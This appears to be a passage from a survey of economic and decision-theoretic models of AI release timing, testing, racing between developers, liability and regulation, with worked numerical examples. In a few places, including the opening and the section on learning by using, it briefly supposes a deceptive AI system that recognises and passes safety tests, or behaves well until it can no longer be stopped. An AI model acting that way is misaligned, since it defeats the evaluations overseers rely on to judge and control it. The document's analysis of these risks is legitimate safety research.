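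These gains depend on the dangerous system failing more often than the safe one. If a deceptive model can recognise a test, as O'Brien and colleagues feared, it might also pass 98% of the time, and a pass would then leave the mean at 20%. Four tests would also provide much less evidence than the calculation implies if they all miss the same problem, because a dangerous system that passed one would probably pass the rest.

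### Bostrom's testing model

Bostrom adds tests to his multiphase model, in which safety progress is fastest just after AGI arrives. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and gives equal probability to initial risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, for a mean of 50%. Safety work then lowers all seven levels by the same proportion.

The developer runs a test each time safety work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. Bostrom chooses this schedule because researchers learn how to probe a system as they make it safer. As in the example above, the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

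The state consists of the date and the seven probabilities. Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, the developer chooses whether to launch or wait. Bostrom solves the problem by backward induction from a final date. For each belief, he compares the value of launching now with the average value of waiting, accounting for how a test due in the next interval would change the belief.

For comparison, he also finds the best single pause for a developer who has the same initial beliefs but no tests.

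| Years until AGI | Safety progress outside the burst | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
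| 20 | 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

(Pauses start when AGI arrives. Progress slows to 2% a year in the long run in every row.)

Tests can make the average launch earlier or later. Without tests, a developer must pause equally long for every system. When that pause is long, as in the second row, tests mainly let safe systems launch sooner, so the average pause falls by two years and the average risk at launch rises slightly. When the pause is short, as in the first row, tests mainly delay dangerous systems. There, a system that started with a risk of 1% waits 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% waits 8.9 years.

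Expected utility rises in every scenario, but the largest gain is only 3.6%. It must rise when tests are free, because the developer could always ignore them. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are. On the schedule in the first row, the developer gets results after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years. Bostrom adds that real tests might help more by showing researchers what to work on.

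As in the version without tests, the policy can still launch very dangerous systems. A system that starts at 99% risk still has a risk of about 38% after 8.9 years. To prevent such launches, a developer would need better tests or a risk limit of the kind discussed in the previous section.

Bostrom also warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results. OpenAI did so when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

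### Learning by waiting

Economists have also studied how fast a whole economy should adopt a promising technology while society is still learning about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can replace an old technology with a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster damages the sectors that use the technology, and some of them cannot switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

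Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

so μ falls for as long as nothing happens. With λ at 10% a year, for example, a belief of 20% falls to 13% after five quiet years and 8% after ten.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

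$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage per unit of quality after a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The terms in square brackets are the old technology's lost output and the net harm from continuing to use the new one, both added up over the future.

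As μ falls, more sectors satisfy the condition, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and typically speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that sector-specific taxes can correct this. A government that can't set such taxes can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

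Their most surprising result is that faster growth can justify slower adoption. Take a sector where the old technology produces 1 unit a year, the new one produces 2, and misuse after a disaster would do 3 units of damage. Let the discount rate be 5%, the old technology's growth rate 1%, λ 10% and η one half. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, the sector should adopt it once μ falls below 27%. At 4%, it should wait until μ falls below 16%. The damage grows with the technology, so a sector stuck with a faster-growing technology loses more. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total value, so a short delay matters less. The result does not always hold early on, because faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one.

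One assumption behind the precautionary argument is that a disaster damages only the sectors that have adopted the technology, so slower adoption limits the loss. But in a model with a catastrophe state, a single release in one sector may end all reward. Gradual release then helps only if it makes catastrophe less likely.

The other assumption is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. Under this assumption, the planner loses no information by keeping adoption low.

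### Learning by using

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends on that second assumption. If regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, while there is still time to respond. Gans finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially when society can reverse it.

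Whether his argument applies to catastrophic risks depends on whether lesser accidents come first. In the running example, the developer learns almost nothing from a safe year of limited release, because it watches only for the catastrophe itself. If the dangerous system instead had a 38% chance of causing a visible but repairable accident during the year, and the safer one a 2% chance, a year of use would be as informative as the test. Patterns of misuse, software faults and unreliable behaviour plausibly produce such warnings, but a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would not.

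Even informative use can lower expected value by more than the information raises it. One test result raises the developer's expected value by about 0.3, while the exposure from a year of limited release at 20% risk lowers it by about 1.7. Use is therefore a poor substitute for testing while a system is very dangerous. It becomes more attractive after safety work has lowered the risk, because the expected loss from exposure is then smaller. Use may also reveal problems that no laboratory test would find.

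Acemoglu and Lensman therefore disagree with Gans mainly about where evidence comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, all of it comes with time, so using the technology adds exposure to harm but no information. For Gans, use produces the evidence, so delaying use also delays finding the harms that the delay is supposed to prevent. Bostrom's position lies between the two, since his developer learns from building and testing the system but not from releasing it. Nobody has measured how much can be learned about AI from each source, and the amount probably differs between harms.

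### A limit on speed

A regulator may have to act without knowing which of these accounts is right, and a company will usually know more than the regulator about its own system. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study regulation when a company learns privately, both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the company might learn and any preferences it might have. The limit caps how fast the company may scale up, and the regulator revises it as information arrives.

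An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), describes a limit on the quantity of the technology, with no additional tax on use below the limit. The company can act on what it knows up to that point, and the regulator's exposure stays limited even if the company is overconfident. Without such regulation, the worst outcomes can be arbitrarily bad. They arise when weak but growing optimism encourages the company to take more and more risk, which could easily happen to a developer with a lengthening record of safe releases.

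Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to follow it later. Time consistency matters for any policy that responds to evidence. A government might announce strict rules and then relax them once a company has invested heavily, and a company that expects this has less reason to take the rules seriously.

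The result supports a type of rule, but a regulator still has to use its own beliefs about the harm to decide how fast is too fast for a particular AI system.

### Planning for the worst case

The Bayesian approach requires initial probabilities, such as Bostrom's equal weights on seven risk levels. A modeller who cannot justify any weights can instead give a range for each unknown figure. A robust MDP, as Suilen and colleagues define it, replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones. The simplest kind gives each transition probability an interval. Researchers in AI and in the formal verification of software developed this idea separately.

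The usual way to analyse a robust MDP is as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The decision-maker picks an action, and nature picks the probabilities in the set that make the result as bad as possible. If 𝒫 is the set of possible transition functions, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(x)=\max_a\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big\{R(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}P(x,a,x')\,V(x')\Big\}$$

For instance, if the developer believes the release risk is between 10% and 30%, it evaluates full release as if the risk were 30%.

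This equation works when nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues give an example without this property, in which one action must be exactly twice as likely as another to lead to a certain state, and the same figure also fixes a probability in a different state. Nature can then no longer choose the worst probability everywhere. Such links are common in practice, because a system that is hard to make safe may also have been dangerous from the start.

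In the running example with only holding and full release, the developer might fear that the starting risk is 50% rather than 20%, or that safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year. If the starting risk is 50%, the developer waits eight years, twice as long as before. If safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year, the release threshold rises from 8.7% to 23.9%. The starting risk of 20% is already below that threshold, so the developer releases at once.

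| Plan | Original figures | Starting risk of 50% | Safety progress of 5% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 53.3 | 33.3 | **53.3** | 33.3 |
| Hold for 4 years | **56.9** | 49.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 |
| Hold for 8 years | 55.6 | **53.1** | 50.6 | 40.6 |
| Hold for 15 years | 50.7 | 50.3 | 47.4 | **41.9** |

(The table gives expected values. The best plan for each set of figures is in bold.)

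More pessimistic assumptions therefore don't always favor waiting. As in Bostrom's timing model, a higher starting risk is a reason to wait, but slower safety progress can be a reason not to. Together, the two can justify a longer wait than either would alone. If the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 5%, the best plan is to hold for 15 years.

How long to hold also depends on how the figures are related. If the developer thinks that either fear could be true but not both, the plan with the best worst case is to hold for six years, but this rises to 15 years if both could be true together. A developer who assumes the two ranges are independent without checking may therefore wait nine years longer than necessary.

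### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

A common objection is that robust planning gives up too much in likely cases to guard against unlikely ones. In the table, a developer who plans for both fears and waits 15 years gets 50.7 if the original figures were right, compared with 56.9 for a four-year wait. The robust calculation leaves out the probability of the bad case, so a one-in-a-thousand possibility has the same influence as an even chance.

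However, robust planning is not always cautious. A developer who plans only for slow safety progress immediately releases a system with a 20% risk. Robust planning protects whatever value the modeller has chosen to maximise. When that value is expected reward, the worst case may be one in which safety work is useless, and the best plan for that case can be dangerous.

Some of the lost value is avoidable. Minimax regret, a related rule, selects the plan whose largest shortfall from the best plan for the same figures is smallest. If the original figures and the two separate fears are the only possibilities, the choice is to hold for five years, which is never more than 1.7 below the best available. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own problem, their quantity limit has the best worst-case guarantee, and they show that it also does better than the other rules with that guarantee, within a broad class,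 however the company learns. A regulator who wants the guarantee therefore doesn't have to give up more in ordinary cases than the guarantee requires.

A more serious problem is that the answer depends on the range, which someone has to choose. If the range includes the possibility that safety research achieves nothing, a developer planning for that case releases at once when the starting risk is below 57% and holds forever when it is above. In many applications of robust MDPs, the intervals come from statistical estimates, and more data narrows them. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so the range is as much a judgment as a Bayesian's initial probabilities.

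Gan faces the same difficulty, because his regulator can make its two promises only if it can rule out very low safety productivity. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but he doesn't think it gives a regulator a number to rely on.

One practical advantage of a range over a single estimate is that a regulator can ask for evidence that would narrow it. In the running example, the most useful evidence would concern safety progress. The developer should release a system with a 20% risk at once if safety progress is below about 6.7% a year, and wait if it is faster. A study that ruled out the slower rates would therefore remove the worst-case argument for immediate release.

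## The argument that rivals change the problem

All the policies so far are for a single decision-maker. The opponent in robust planning is imaginary, and other developers have appeared only as part of the background risk m or as a fixed deadline. Critics of this approach think it leaves out the main reason developers release early. A real rival watches the developer and responds. A developer that waits a year may lose little if the rival also waits, but a great deal if the rival releases first, so estimating the loss requires predicting what the rival will do.

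### From a decision process to a game

A stochastic game is an MDP with several decision-makers. They share one state, but each player chooses its own action and has its own reward, and the combination of actions determines the odds of the next state. If the rival takes action σ(x) in state x, the developer's Bellman equation becomes

$$V(x)=\max_a\Big\{R\big(x,a,\sigma(x)\big)+\beta\sum_{x'}P\big(x,a,\sigma(x),x'\big)\,V(x')\Big\}$$

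If the rival's policy σ is fixed, the developer's problem is an ordinary MDP. But the rival faces the same kind of problem, with the developer's policy in place of σ. If each policy is a best response to the other from every state, the pair is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A game can have several such equilibria, and all of them may be worse for the players than what they could achieve by cooperating.

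Suppose a second developer in the running example has an identical system, and limited release is not an option. If both release in the same year, each earns 2 a year, as before. If only one releases, it earns 3 a year and the latecomer earns 1. Because the two systems share the same faults, the risk p is the same whether one or both are released, and a failure ends all reward for both developers. At a release risk of 20%, the values to one developer are as follows.

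| This developer's choice | Rival releases now | Rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| Hold | 26.7 | 56.9, if both hold for four years and then release together |

Releasing is better in both columns, so both developers release. Each gets 53.3 instead of 56.9, and the total probability of catastrophe is 20% instead of 10%.

A plan to release together later doesn't help, because each developer would gain by releasing a year early. Releasing alone now is worth 100(1 − p), while holding for a year and then releasing together is worth 1 + 64.3(1 − 0.8p). Releasing alone is worth more whenever p is below about 71%, and longer plans fail for the same reason. A developer without rivals would hold until the risk fell to 8.7%, but these two release at any risk up to about 71%. Even if the prize for being first were small, with the first mover earning 2.2 a year and the latecomer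 1.8, they would still release at any risk up to about 37%.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim: in a race like this, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the players deploy. Two players compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment has a sunk cost of I and succeeds with probability π. After a success, the second mover gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. After a failure, both lose D. The leader's and follower's payoffs are

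$$L=(1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A player prefers leading to following when L is greater than F. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, and the threshold for moving first is

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

The leader's own expected payoff is positive only above a different threshold, which does include D:

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\,\pi}$$

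With a sunk cost of 1, a second-mover share of 0.2, a success probability of 0.8 and a catastrophe loss D of 10, the threshold for moving first is 1/0.48, or about 2.1, and the break-even threshold is 3/0.64, or about 4.7. Between these thresholds, a player deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this interval the suicide region. Raising D to 100 leaves the lower threshold at 2.1 but raises the upper one to 32.8, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

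The region exists only if D is large enough. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the condition from Tan's two thresholds: D must exceed IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is about 1.7 here. (The condition printed in Tan's proof also contains V, which has no place in a comparison of the two thresholds.)

The race can get worse when each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system would succeed with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Following then carries a larger expected loss than leading, and with D = 10 the threshold for moving first falls from 2.1 to zero. The most worried player therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players'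 estimates of D.

### What happens if nobody deploys

The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys anyway with the same chance of failure. Under that assumption, waiting offers no protection. At V = 3, leading is worth −1.08 and following is worth −1.52, so the players race. But if neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than leading or following. A player who is confident that its rival will hold should therefore hold too, partly because of D.

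Tan acknowledges this alternative, citing a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas he assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. His comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. A country that refrains from a first strike may keep the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant it is to strike. In Tan's race, one side's restraint provides no safety because the other side keeps accelerating.

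In the two-developer example, if the rival is certain to release, adding a catastrophe cost K lowers the value of releasing and of holding by the same amount, pK, so K doesn't affect the choice. If the rival would hold for another year, setting K at 100 lowers the highest risk at which the developers release from 71% to 49%. Tan's result is therefore correct for a player who is sure that the other will release, but it doesn't show that danger can never restrain a race.

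Even perfect trust would not solve the whole problem, because each player ignores its rival's share of the expected loss. In Tan's example, a planner who adds up both players' payoffs would deploy only when V exceeds 6.25, but a player gains by deploying when V is between 4.7 and 6.25, even if its rival would have held.

### When rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race between two firms that can respond to each other at any moment. The state consists of the capability of each firm's AI and a safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of society's preparations. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one, and the safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g below one. While the more capable AI is above the safety threshold, both firms face a hazard of disaster that would permanently end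 their profits. The hazard is zero once the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Progress by one firm therefore raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, while equal progress raises both firms' profits.

They compare two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed, and the leader may pause to let it catch up. Pacing does not start if the leader is already very far ahead of safety, because the leader would lose too much by waiting and so keeps racing.

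Suppose, for illustration, that developing at full speed adds 12 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and takes 10 from its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, so a firm that keeps pace with it develops at half speed. Profits then grow by 2% a year if both firms race and by 1% if both pace. If one firm paces while its rival races, its profit shrinks by 4% a year. A firm therefore gives up one percentage point of annual growth when both slow down, but six when it slows down alone.

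| Yearly hazard while the leading system is ahead of safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Racing, but not pacing |
| 1% to 6% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 6% | Pacing, but not racing |

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises as the leading system gets further ahead of safety, the model uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Faster safety progress and greater danger both favour pacing. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

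In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, permanent pacing is worth 25 years of current profit and racing is worth 16.7. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if the other is committed to racing.

Danger restrains the firms in this model but not in Tan's, mainly because a firm here can respond after its rival moves. A firm that sees its competitor speed up can do the same, so cheating brings only a brief advantage. In Tan's model and the two-developer example, the first deployment settles the contest before the other side can respond. Ordinary competition over successive AI models is more like the pacing model, though a breakthrough that gave one developer lasting dominance would be more like Tan's.

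The pacing result also requires firms to see each other's progress. If a firm can develop a new system in secret for a while, it can build a lead that its rival cannot undo. With the figures above and a hazard of 1.1% a year, the result holds only if neither firm can hide its progress for more than about six months. At 1.5% the limit is two and a half years, and at 3% it is about ten years. Above 6%, the result holds no matter how long firms can hide their progress.

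Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a known, steady speed whatever the firms do, and that everyone can see when it has caught up. If firms disagreed about how safe the leading system was, one might mistake another's ordinary progress for cheating and carry out its threat to race.

### Racing to release, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also make firms release too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to deploy their AI in the first of two periods or to test it privately and decide in the second. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. If a firm deploys a safe system in the first period and its rival enters in the second, the first firm keeps more than half the market.

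Suppose two firms' AI systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns the whole market a profit of 1 in the first period, an unsafe one costs its owner 5, and the second period counts double. Testing is perfect, and an early mover keeps 70% of the market. If both firms test first, each expects a profit of 0.8. If one deploys early while the other tests, the early mover expects 0.92 and the other expects 0.48. The other firm therefore does better by deploying early too. Both then expect 0.7, less than if both had tested, and society faces a 20% chance of a harm that testing would have prevented.

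Now suppose that testing reveals nothing and an unsafe system costs its owner 10. Early deployment is then the only way to learn whether the systems are safe, and the two firms together would gain 0.4 from it. But a firm that deploys alone expects to lose 0.08, because it bears the whole cost of failure while its competitor learns the result and takes 30% of the market. So neither firm deploys first, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

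Firms have a stronger incentive to race when their technologies are similar, because two safe systems are then more likely to end up competing and an early lead is worth more. Fear of missing out can also cause a race even when both firms waiting would be another equilibrium. Too little entry is a concern mainly for harms that society can survive, because when failure is irreversible, a competitor that waits for the result gains nothing from learning it.

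The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

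More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below that critical number, so a limit on computing power could help in one market and harm another. Mergers can improve welfare, contrary to the usual preference for more competition.

### An experiment with human players

These models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Unsafe moved the company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and it paid more in each round whatever the opponent did.

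The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

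Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The prize may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group.

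Further unplanned analysis found that people responded to their opponents' choices. Among participants who were level with their opponents and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made another Safe choice more likely. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices, and only barely (p = 0.048). For a participant who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made a Safe choice slightly less likely.

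The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The results support the idea that unsafe behaviour provokes more unsafe behaviour, which is important for pacing. But each setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment didn't test Tan's claim about a catastrophe that everyone shares.

### Limited liability

A developer may also take too much risk because it cannot lose more than it owns, which is called limited liability. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) model this with an MDP whose state is the agent's remaining budget. A loss larger than the budget counts only as the loss of the budget, and the process ends when nothing is left.

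In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left, and its budget is the user's remaining patience, 10 units. A moderate answer gains 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The moderate answer is better if losses count in full. But the assistant can lose only 10, so for it the moderate answer averages 8 and the extreme answer averages 9, and it chooses the extreme answer.

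The same arithmetic applies to a company, but ruin also ends all future reward, so a firm with good prospects has a reason to be careful. Limited liability is therefore most dangerous in firms that have little to lose. If the developer in the running example will run out of money after this year unless it releases, then releasing is worth 66.7(1 − p) and not releasing is worth a last reward of 1, so it releases at any risk below 98.5%.

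Even a prosperous developer weighs only its own loss. In the running example, it waits four years instead of seven because it ignores a loss of 100 to the rest of society.

Choi and colleagues show, with a single firm, that making firms pay for all the harm they cause is not necessarily the best policy. Suppose a safe system earns the firm 1 and benefits consumers by 3, while an unsafe one does harm worth 40. In a one-period choice, society gains from deployment if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 9.1%. A firm liable for the full 40 would deploy only below 2.4%, because it ignores the benefit to consumers. Reducing its liability to 10 would raise its threshold to society's 9.1%. But if the firm had only 2 to lose, it would deploy at any risk below 33%.

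Liability also removes the cancellation in Tan's model, provided only the player who deploys has to pay. In the numerical example above, an extra penalty of 10 for failure would raise the threshold for moving first from 2.1 to the planner's 6.25. If the second mover got nothing, the penalty would have to be 20, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could collect the penalty after extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

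Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. In his formula, however, the developer pays the penalty only if the system fails, while his text says that an uncertified developer would forfeit the deposit whether or not it fails. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 2 would be enough in the example. The scheme would then depend mostly on certification, so it would be only as reliable as the certifier's judgment.

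Sharing the prize is an alternative to penalties. Raising the second mover's share from 20% to 40% would also lift Tan's threshold to 6.25. In the two-developer example, sharing has to be almost complete because the fourth year of holding is worth only about 0.2 to each developer. A developer would release a year early if moving first earned it 2.02 a year instead of 2.

### Pausing without a lead

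In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to this argument. The hazard depends only on the more capable system, so a firm that pauses while behind gives up profit without making anyone safer. Pausing while level doesn't lower the hazard either if the rival carries on at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps developing until it catches up.

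But the change also affects what rivals can expect. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level slow down because each expects the other to do the same. If one of them will pause only when it is ahead, a level competitor has less reason to slow down. A promise to slow down whenever competitors do would avoid both a useless pause and this loss of trust.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI capabilities development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several competing companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon voiced support. Their model suggests that such statements could help move an industry from racing to pacing if the hazard is in the middle range, where both are equilibria. In the low range, each firm would still gain by racing while the others paced.

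Independent evaluators inside the companies would make pacing easier because firms could not hide their progress for as long. Tan is more cautious about monitoring. He expects it to calm a race while deployment is far off, but a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### The planner as a benchmark

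Defenders of the single-planner model can accept all of this and still find the model useful, because the planner's solution is a benchmark for judging how wasteful a race is. Tan compares the race with a planner who maximises the players' combined payoff, and Choi and colleagues compare theirs with both the firms' joint profit and social welfare. In the two-developer example, the best joint plan is the original four-year hold. The developers could agree to aim for it, or a regulator could enforce it.

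The benchmark depends on whose losses the planner counts. Tan's planner counts only the two players, though a global catastrophe would harm everyone else too. If ten equally exposed parties stood to lose 10 each, the planner's threshold in Tan's example would rise from 6.25 to 26.25. A treaty that is ideal for the two competitors could therefore be reckless for the other eight parties.

The planner's solution is also poor advice for a developer acting alone. In the two-developer example, a developer that holds while the other releases at once halves its own value and leaves the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Holding helps only if it changes what the rival does, or if the rival's system is safer. A developer that wants to follow the planner's policy therefore needs a reason to expect others to follow it too.

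## How the answer depends on the probabilities

To use any of these models, a lone developer or a treaty planner needs the same three probabilities: the release risk, the safety progress from a year of waiting, and the background risk during the wait. Two people who agree about what to maximise can still choose release dates ten years apart if they disagree about these figures. The running example uses 20%, 20% a year and 0.5% a year, respectively, but there is little evidence for any of these values.

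### Changing one probability at a time

The table changes one figure and keeps the others at their original values, with holding and full release as the only actions. Delays are in whole years because the developer decides once a year.

| Figure changed | Value | Release threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting release risk | 5% | 8.7% | none |
| | 10% | 8.7% | 1 year |
| | **20%** | **8.7%** | **4 years** |
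| | 50% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| | 75% | 8.7% | 10 years |
| Safety progress per year | 5% | 23.9% | none |
| | 10% | 15.1% | 3 years |
| | **20%** | **8.7%** | **4 years** |
| | 50% | 3.8% | 3 years |
| | 90% | 2.2% | 1 year |
| Background risk per year | 0% | 6.7% | 5 years |
| | **0.5%** | **8.7%** | **4 years** |
| | 2% | 14.4% | 2 years |

(Bold marks the original figures.)

The starting risk does not affect the threshold because the developer compares releasing now with releasing next year, and the value of each option depends only on how dangerous the system is today. The decision is therefore the same whether a system started at 8% risk or reached 8% after years of work. A higher starting risk only increases the time needed to reach the threshold. If the risk falls by 20% a year, each doubling of the starting risk adds about three years.

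A higher background risk always shortens the wait. Each year of waiting becomes more dangerous, so the developer accepts a riskier release rather than wait longer. If the background risk is above about 3.7% a year, a developer with a 20% release risk does not wait at all.

The optimal delay first rises and then falls as safety progress gets faster, as it did in Bostrom's timing model. Delaying a perfectly safe system by a year reduces the developer's reward by 1.32 units. With progress of 5%, the first year of waiting reduces expected losses from a failed release by only 1.11, so waiting isn't worthwhile. With progress of 50%, the first year reduces them by 6.9, the second by 3.4 and the third by 1.7, but the fourth would reduce them by only 0.9 because so little risk is left.

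### Tornado charts

Analysts often summarise a table like this in a tornado chart. They choose a plausible range for each input, solve the model at both ends of the range while keeping the other inputs at their original values, and draw a horizontal bar between the two results. They stack the bars with the longest at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. In an MDP, the analyst has to solve for the best policy again at each end, since a developer who knew the new value would act on it.

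| Input | Range | Value of the best plan | Loss from keeping the four-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting release risk | 5% to 75% | 63.3 to 51.6 | 2.9 at 5%, 7.7 at 75% |
| Safety progress | 5% to 50% | 53.3 to 61.3 | 1.1 at 5%, 0.4 at 50% |
| Background risk | 0% to 2% | 58.2 to 54.5 | 0.2 at 0%, 0.8 at 2% |

The third column gives the usual bars, which show how much each figure changes the value of the best plan. They are of limited use for choosing a release date, because a figure can greatly affect the outcome and hardly affect the decision. Safety progress changes the value of the best plan by 8 units, but a developer who sticks to four years loses at most 1.1 if the true figure is at either end of the range. The last column, which gives this loss, is therefore the better guide to which figure deserves more research.

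A tornado chart of delays would be misleading for safety progress, because the ends of its range give delays of zero and three years, and the bar between them would leave out the original answer of four years. Whenever the result rises and then falls, the analyst has to check the middle of the range as well. Tornado charts also vary one input at a time, so they don't show how inputs combine. With a 5% rate of progress, the best choice is immediate release if the starting risk is 20%, but a wait of 23 years if it is 75%.

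### Varying everything at once

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis, a standard method in health economics, varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a value for every input and solves the MDP with those values. The result is a distribution of best policies. The analyst can also average the value of one fixed policy over all the draws, which shows how good that policy is for someone who will never learn the true input values.

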